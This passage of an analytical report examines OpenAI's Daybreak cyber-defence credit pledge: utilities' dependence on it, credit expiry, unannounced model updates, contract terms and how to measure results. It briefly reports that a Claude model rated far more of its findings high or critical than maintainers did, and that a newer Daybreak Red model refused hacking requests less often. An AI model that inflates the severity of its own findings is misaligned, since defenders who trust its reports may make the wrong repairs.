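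Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, attended the September meeting, whose agenda included the effect of data-center security on the grid. OpenAI therefore has reason to want utilities' goodwill whether or not they buy Daybreak. It also loses if the grid fails, so it shares its neighbors' interest in keeping the grid running.

The Next Web focused more on investors, writing on September 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock market listings and had an interest in showing that powerful models came with visible guardrails. OpenAI had confidentially filed draft paperwork in June but warned that a listing "may be a while", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). On September 11, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" with "everything happening with safety", as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms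 OpenAI won't go public this year*.

Anthropic (2026) went ahead, and on November 18 it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The Next Web's point therefore applied sooner to Anthropic, which has its own credit programs for defenders. OpenAI's delay makes it less likely that the pledge was preparation for an imminent share sale. But OpenAI still expects to list eventually, and Altman's reason for waiting suggests that its reputation for safety will matter when it does.

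OpenAI clearly has commercial reasons for the pledge, but those reasons don't determine whether the help works. If Daybreak finds a security flaw in a community bank's website and the bank fixes it, the customers are safer whatever OpenAI hoped to gain. Motive matters more where outsiders have to rely on the company's own account. A company that sells AI may be slow to tell a utility that a firewall would do more good, and it can choose which successes to publicize.

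### How dependence forms

The Next Web wrote that the subsidy lowers the cost of defense but also "installs OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking". This goes too far if taken literally, since OpenAI doesn't propose to let the models dose chlorine or move money. Utilities and banks would depend on the models for the security work around those systems.

In their first month with Daybreak, the two IT employees at a hypothetical community bank connect it to their code and activity logs, register their hardware keys and write instructions describing the bank's systems. By the third month, they plan each week's work from Daybreak's report and have let the license for an older scanner lapse. By the sixth, the bank's auditor expects to see the report, and a new employee has never sorted findings any other way. Each step saves time, but to replace Daybreak,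 the bank would have to reconnect its systems, rewrite the instructions and retrain its staff, as well as pay for the new product.

Some uses create much less dependence than others. A utility that uses Daybreak once to clear a backlog of flaws keeps the benefit after its credits run out, because the flaws stay fixed. Brockman's argument about a defender's window mainly supports that kind of use. A utility that relies on a model to check its logs every day loses that protection as soon as access ends.

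OpenAI also encourages continuous use. In its announcement, it promoted its Defense Factory, a "continuous, agent-first operation" that finds flaws and prepares tested fixes for review. OpenAI published the design so that other defenders could adapt it, which could reduce dependence if the design also works with other companies' models.

Users can also lose access through OpenAI's mistakes. On a help page for Daybreak, OpenAI apologized for an error that had disrupted access and told users who had received its email to apply again. It said it would review their applications under its current eligibility requirements, and that reapplying "does not guarantee approval or restored access". A bank in that position could lose part of its defenses with no assurance of getting it back.

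### What happens when the credits run out

OpenAI wants the whole $1 billion used within six months, but it did not announce an expiry date for each recipient's credits. Under its general *Service Credit Terms*, unused credits expire a year after purchase or issue unless the company specifies otherwise. A busy utility could use up its credits long before then.

A water system that used $20,000 of credits in six months would then have to pay $40,000 a year at list price to continue at the same rate. Divided among 2,000 households, that is a modest $20 each, but the total is almost 27 times MS-ISAC's lowest membership fee, which was already expected to be hard for the neediest local governments to pay.

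A utility may also be unable to raise the money quickly. Mak noted that regulation can limit how much technology spending utilities recover through higher rates. An investor-owned utility generally has to persuade a state commission that a cost is reasonable before adding it to customers' bills. Until the commission decides, shareholders may have to cover the cost. A town-owned utility usually needs the town council to approve its budget. Credits that arrive in October could run out in April, months before a budget year that starts in July.

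Free credits can also postpone scrutiny. A commission or council has little reason to examine a tool that adds nothing to its budget. It may not ask whether the tool is worth its price until the bill arrives, when staff already depend on it.

Public bodies can fall back on OpenAI's September agreement with the General Services Administration, which runs for several years. It gives state, local and tribal governments half-price usage and waives a license fee that is normally $15 per user per month. If a town owns the water system in the example, the system might be able to keep using the service for about $20,000 a year. A community bank or an investor-owned utility does not get that discount and may have to pay full price.

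### Model updates that bypass a utility's checks

A utility that keeps paying can still find that the product has changed. Keirsten Brager described this problem in *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September post for Patrick Miller's consultancy, Ampyx Cyber. The post did not discuss the pledge. Utilities have established procedures for requesting, testing, approving and recording changes to important systems.

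Brager listed changes that may never enter this process. A vendor may switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years ago. An employee may connect an approved tool to a new data source, or a model update may alter the recommendation an operator sees.

Under CIP-010, a North American Electric Reliability Corporation security standard for the bulk power grid, a utility keeps a baseline record of how important systems are set up and compares later changes with it. A model on OpenAI's servers can change without altering anything in that baseline, so the utility's check can miss the update.

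Suppose Daybreak ranks an exposed gateway as a utility's most urgent problem on Monday. On Tuesday, OpenAI updates the model, and the gateway drops to ninth place. The utility's staff have no obvious reason to check the ranking, since they haven't changed anything.

Daybreak's models have changed quickly. Companies endorsing OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, which began in June, referred to GPT-5.5 on the program's web page. By August, Daybreak Blue included GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September OpenAI was planning to add Astra. One new version of Daybreak Red's specialized model was also much less likely than its predecessor to refuse advanced hacking requests. A team authorized only to look for flaws might want warning before its tool becomes much more likely to comply with requests to exploit them.

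Brager recommended that utilities first list their AI tools, what data each one uses and how its output affects the work. They can then decide which changes need testing. She gave no example of an update causing trouble at a utility, and waterworks and banks have different rules from the power grid. Refusing updates would also be risky, because they correct mistakes. If an engineer reviews every fix before installing it, a bad one may do little harm, but that review won't catch a serious flaw that the updated tool has ranked lower or left out.

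### Replies to the worry about dependence

Free introductory access is common in security, which makes OpenAI's offer less suspicious but doesn't make the product easier to leave. Anthropic also gave credits to defenders, through Project Glasswing, but it announced in advance what participants would pay per token when the credits ended, so they could estimate the cost of continuing. OpenAI did not include such a price in its announcement.

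Another reply is that customers can get Daybreak through security products they already use. Mboizi argued that this lets enterprises keep their existing infrastructure "rather than being vendor-locked". This works best if the security vendor can change models. SentinelOne, one of OpenAI's partners, said it had designed its AI service to use several models from the start, so it could presumably replace OpenAI's model without making customers rebuild their systems.

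If a product works only with OpenAI's model, the customer still depends on OpenAI through another company. TrendAI, also a partner, presented its customers' never having to deal with the model directly as an advantage. This may make the product easier to use, but it may also make customers less likely to notice when the model changes.

A utility with no budget may have very little help available besides OpenAI's. On the day of the pledge, Utility Dive's newsletter *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026) reported that CISA was ending six free cybersecurity assessments for infrastructure operators. Tatyana Bolton, executive director of the OT Cybersecurity Coalition, blamed severe budget cuts. Such a utility should probably take the credits and fix what it can. But without an alternative, it would have little bargaining power if OpenAI later raised the price or changed the rules.

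### Contract terms that would reduce the risk

A recipient needs to know in writing how long its credits last and what it will pay afterward, but OpenAI gave neither detail in its announcement. OpenAI's general credit terms rule out most refunds and all transfers, so a county could not pass its unused credits to a nearby village. Benefits from OpenAI's separate program for open-source maintainers are also non-transferable, and they may expire if the recipient doesn't activate them in time.

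The terms should also cover data. To use Daybreak fully, a utility would have to share its code, system settings and unfixed flaws, which together could help an attacker. OpenAI tells applicants not to put such details on the application form, but the work requires them. A contract should state whether OpenAI may train models on this material, how long it may keep the material, who can see it and how soon OpenAI would report a breach. OpenAI has general terms for business customers, but it did not explain in the announcement how they apply to subsidized users, whose activity it monitors for misuse.

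To leave without starting again, a recipient would need to export its findings and instructions in a form other products can read. It would also need notice before losing access, and a quick way to appeal if OpenAI cut it off by mistake. Advance notice of model updates, with time to compare the old and new versions, would address much of Brager's concern. OpenAI included none of these terms in its announcement, though it may agree to some in individual contracts.

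A village is unlikely to get such terms alone, but a larger buyer might. The General Services Administration obtained a discount for government bodies across the country in a single agreement. The Center for Internet Security could ask for data and exit terms on behalf of everyone in the MS-ISAC pilot, and publish them with the guidance it has promised.

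## How to judge the pledge, and what had been delivered by December 2026

OpenAI's only public target for the pledge was for recipients to use the full $1 billion within six months. The company can easily count usage, but a high figure would not show that any town or utility had become safer. To judge whether they had, outsiders would need to know what changed on recipients' systems and whether services kept running. The table uses an invented water utility to show how the possible measures differ.

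| Measure | The invented utility | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | OpenAI issues $20,000 in credits | How much help was on offer | Whether anyone used it |
| Use | Two employees use $6,000 of the credits | That staff had the time and permission to run the tools | Whether they acted on the results |
| Output | The model reports 80 flaws; staff confirm 30 and fix 12 | Which weaknesses the utility closed | Whether attackers would have used them |
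| Outcome | The water stays on all year | That residents kept their service | Whether Daybreak was the reason |

Residents care most about the last row, but it is the hardest to attribute to OpenAI. The company's own target belongs in the second row, where a number can rise without much benefit. A utility that runs the same scan every night uses many credits but learns little. If OpenAI cut its prices, the same work would use fewer credits, and the program would seem to be falling short.

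OpenAI also gave a better standard in its announcement, writing that the goal was "not just to find more vulnerabilities, but to fix them faster". This measures output, though OpenAI gave no number for it.

### Whether 2,000 organizations become 20,000

The Next Web wrote that the useful measure six months after the announcement would be how far the number of organizations using Daybreak had grown from 2,000 toward 20,000. This is a better measure than the dollar figure because a few heavy users can't inflate it.

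But the test doesn't measure whether organizations are better protected. An organization can count as approved even if nobody there ever logs in. OpenAI has already promised to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, and the United States has tens of thousands of local governments. If enough of them were verified, the total could pass 20,000 before most had fixed anything.

The starting figure is also a poor baseline. OpenAI counted "organizations and workspaces", and one company may have several workspaces, which are shared accounts. The total could grow tenfold without including many rural water districts. It could also omit some organizations the pledge helps, since a bank that gets help through a security vendor may never have a Daybreak account.

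A count of the small utilities, towns and banks that had used Daybreak in the past month would be more informative, though it wouldn't show whether they fixed what they found.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The Next Web argued that fixing vulnerabilities is harder than finding them, citing Project Glasswing, Anthropic's credit program for defenders. The Next Web wrote that Mythos had found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month and that "the patches could not keep up".

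The number comes from a May update in which Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software. Anthropic rated the flaws high or critical, its top two grades, so not all were critical. Partners can fix their own products without telling the public, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws remain unfixed.

Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's separate work on open-source software, because it publishes a ledger of those findings. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed the November 2 version in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an article for Infosecurity Magazine,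 divided those entries as follows:

- 217 fixed;
- 4,866 reported to maintainers, with no fix recorded;
- 193 not yet reported;
- 1,654 duplicates;
- 419 withdrawn.

Garrity found that total findings grew by nearly 12,000 between September 8 and November 2, while recorded fixes grew by 15. He called the figures "damning".

Anthropic's own count of fixes is higher than VulnCheck's 217. Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 flaws on its dashboard as reported to maintainers, who had released fixes for 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German analysis, explained that VulnCheck's 217 are the ones among those 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger. About 4% of reported flaws had a fix by VulnCheck's count and about 12% by Anthropic's. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement for its products, which may explain the harsh tone but doesn't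 make the numbers wrong.

Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates, meaning suspected flaws that no outside expert has checked and nobody has reported to maintainers. Dividing either count of fixes by all the findings, which gives 0.6% for VulnCheck's count, therefore doesn't show that maintainers are slow to fix flaws.

Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the article appeared, but in May it had explained the low number of fixes by saying that many reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing details, that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and that some maintainers were so overloaded they had asked it to slow down. The 90-day explanation probably still applied to some reports in November, since Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger in the previous two months.

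In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) added that the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings, having reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. In response, Anthropic launched a free scanner that open-source projects can ask to join. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

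That moves some of the checking from Anthropic to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Poireault, he had gone through 34 by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The other nine were still undecided.

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings its outside reviewers examined were real. The curl result doesn't refute this, because the reviewers had seen only about 17% of all candidates, and the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. Still, each false alarm takes somebody hours, and a count of findings doesn't include that time.

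Counts of findings can also shrink. Anthropic's count of the flaws it had reported was lower in November than a month earlier. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reports were duplicates, which the company stopped counting.

OpenAI's open-source program, Patch the Planet, has a better ratio of accepted fixes to reported issues. By November, OpenAI reported 1,885 issues in 65 projects, with 661 patches written and 458 accepted by maintainers, or an accepted fix for about 24% of issues. The ratio is probably better because OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits check each finding and test a patch before asking a maintainer to look at it. Cornelißen's own small service had reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and 80% of those flaws had been fixed. He also credited the checking beforehand rather than the model, though he too has a service to promote.

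The two companies' rates are not directly comparable, because OpenAI doesn't say how much checking a finding needs before it counts as an issue. OpenAI also works closely with 65 projects, while Anthropic has reported flaws to 680. The difference in rates still suggests that the people working between the model and the maintainer matter a lot.

### How far the comparison applies to utilities

Like an open-source maintainer, a utility can receive more findings than it has time to deal with, but its task may be easier in other ways. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's program, it must confirm the flaw, write a report, contact the maintainer and wait, whereas a water district that finds an open firewall port can close it the same day. Anthropic reported in May that businesses had used its Claude Security tool to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and said this went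 faster than the open-source work largely because the businesses were fixing their own code. The businesses' results are a better precedent than the ledger for fixing a utility's settings and passwords.

The precedent is worse for software the utility buys, because the utility has to wait for the manufacturer's patch and then install it. Anthropic cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed. Its count of fixes doesn't cover installation, which is much of a utility's work.

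If Daybreak finds the same flaw in one model of controller at 300 utilities, the manufacturer has to write one patch, which all 300 utilities then have to install. Someone could report this as one flaw or 300, and could call it fixed when the patch comes out or a year later, when the last utility installs it. To judge the pledge, readers need to know how many confirmed flaws recipients have fixed on running systems and how long that took.

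Severity ratings also need an independent check. Cornelißen cited an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. If Daybreak's models overrate severity to a similar degree, a utility that trusts their ratings could use a rare maintenance window on the wrong repair.

### What OpenAI had delivered

The clearest addition since the announcement is OpenAI's September 23 offer to give the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak for defending civilian infrastructure. OpenAI is working with the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Citing the BBC, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI opens its Daybreak cyber defence programme to Ukraine* that the access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol.

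Ukraine clearly needs the help, as its national response team, CERT-UA, handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecommunications. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos welcomed the offer as support for a strong but overstretched team, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), which relayed the BBC's interviews. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense think tank, said that technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return.

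MacColl added that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google. It would therefore be hard to credit Daybreak alone for any improvement there. Success in Ukraine would also be weak evidence that Daybreak could help a small American town, because CERT-UA's specialists have years of practice defending against Russian attacks.

OpenAI had promised to include partner countries within weeks, and its offer to Ukraine met that timetable. It is less clear whether any other country has joined under the pledge. Stan reported that OpenAI said defenders in France, Germany, Poland and elsewhere in Europe were using its cyber models, but they were already doing so by September 23. OpenAI also said that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had used the models to find vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on, and that all the vulnerabilities had since been fixed.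 This is the right kind of result to report, though ENISA is a well-staffed agency.

As of early December, OpenAI, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the recipients do not appear to have published any figures on enrollment, credits used or fixes made under the $1 billion pledge. Some figures may exist in less visible places, such as a town council's minutes. OpenAI's page of results covers only its open-source work, much of which belongs to the older $17 million program. For the pledge, the page only invites organizations to register their interest.

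The Center for Internet Security gave no date for the guidance it has promised to publish from its pilot with OpenAI. A useful progress report from either partner would include

- how many organizations of each type have applied, gained access and used it;
- the value of credits issued and used, and what recipients paid themselves;
- how many flaws staff confirmed, how many they fixed on running systems, and how long the fixes took;
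- how many hours trainers and outside experts spent helping.

OpenAI already publishes such numbers for open-source projects, so it knows how to collect them. Utilities have good reason to keep their weaknesses secret, but sector-wide totals would not show an attacker where to look.

The lack of figures is not yet evidence of failure, because the six-month target runs to early March 2027 and December 3 was the halfway point. At a steady pace, recipients would have used about $500 million by then, but a slow start would be normal for a program that has to verify and train applicants. A plant that found a flaw in October might also have to wait until spring to fix it.

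### Why attack counts can mislead

Comparing cyberattacks on essential services before and after the pledge would be unreliable in March, because AI-assisted attacks reportedly increased in the autumn. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*.

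Figures from Japan give a rough idea of the scale of the problem. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

With a change that large, break-ins could increase even at utilities that Daybreak was helping. For example, attackers might try to get into a group of utilities 200 times one winter and succeed ten times, then try 600 times the next winter and succeed 15 times. Break-ins would rise by half, but the share of attempts that succeeded would fall from 5% to 2.5%. Daybreak might not be the cause of that drop, since low-effort automated attacks may fail more often. And a utility that starts analyzing its logs will notice intrusions it used to miss.

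Low numbers are ambiguous too. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity took this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but the low number could also mean that owners installed the fixes in time.

A fairer test would compare recipients with similar applicants still waiting for access, over the same months. Successful attacks on any one utility are rare, so the comparison would work better with measures that change sooner, such as the number of controllers reachable from the internet or the days taken to fix a serious flaw. Researchers can count exposed controllers by scanning the internet, without relying on reports from OpenAI or the utility. The British agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which supports measuring basics like these.
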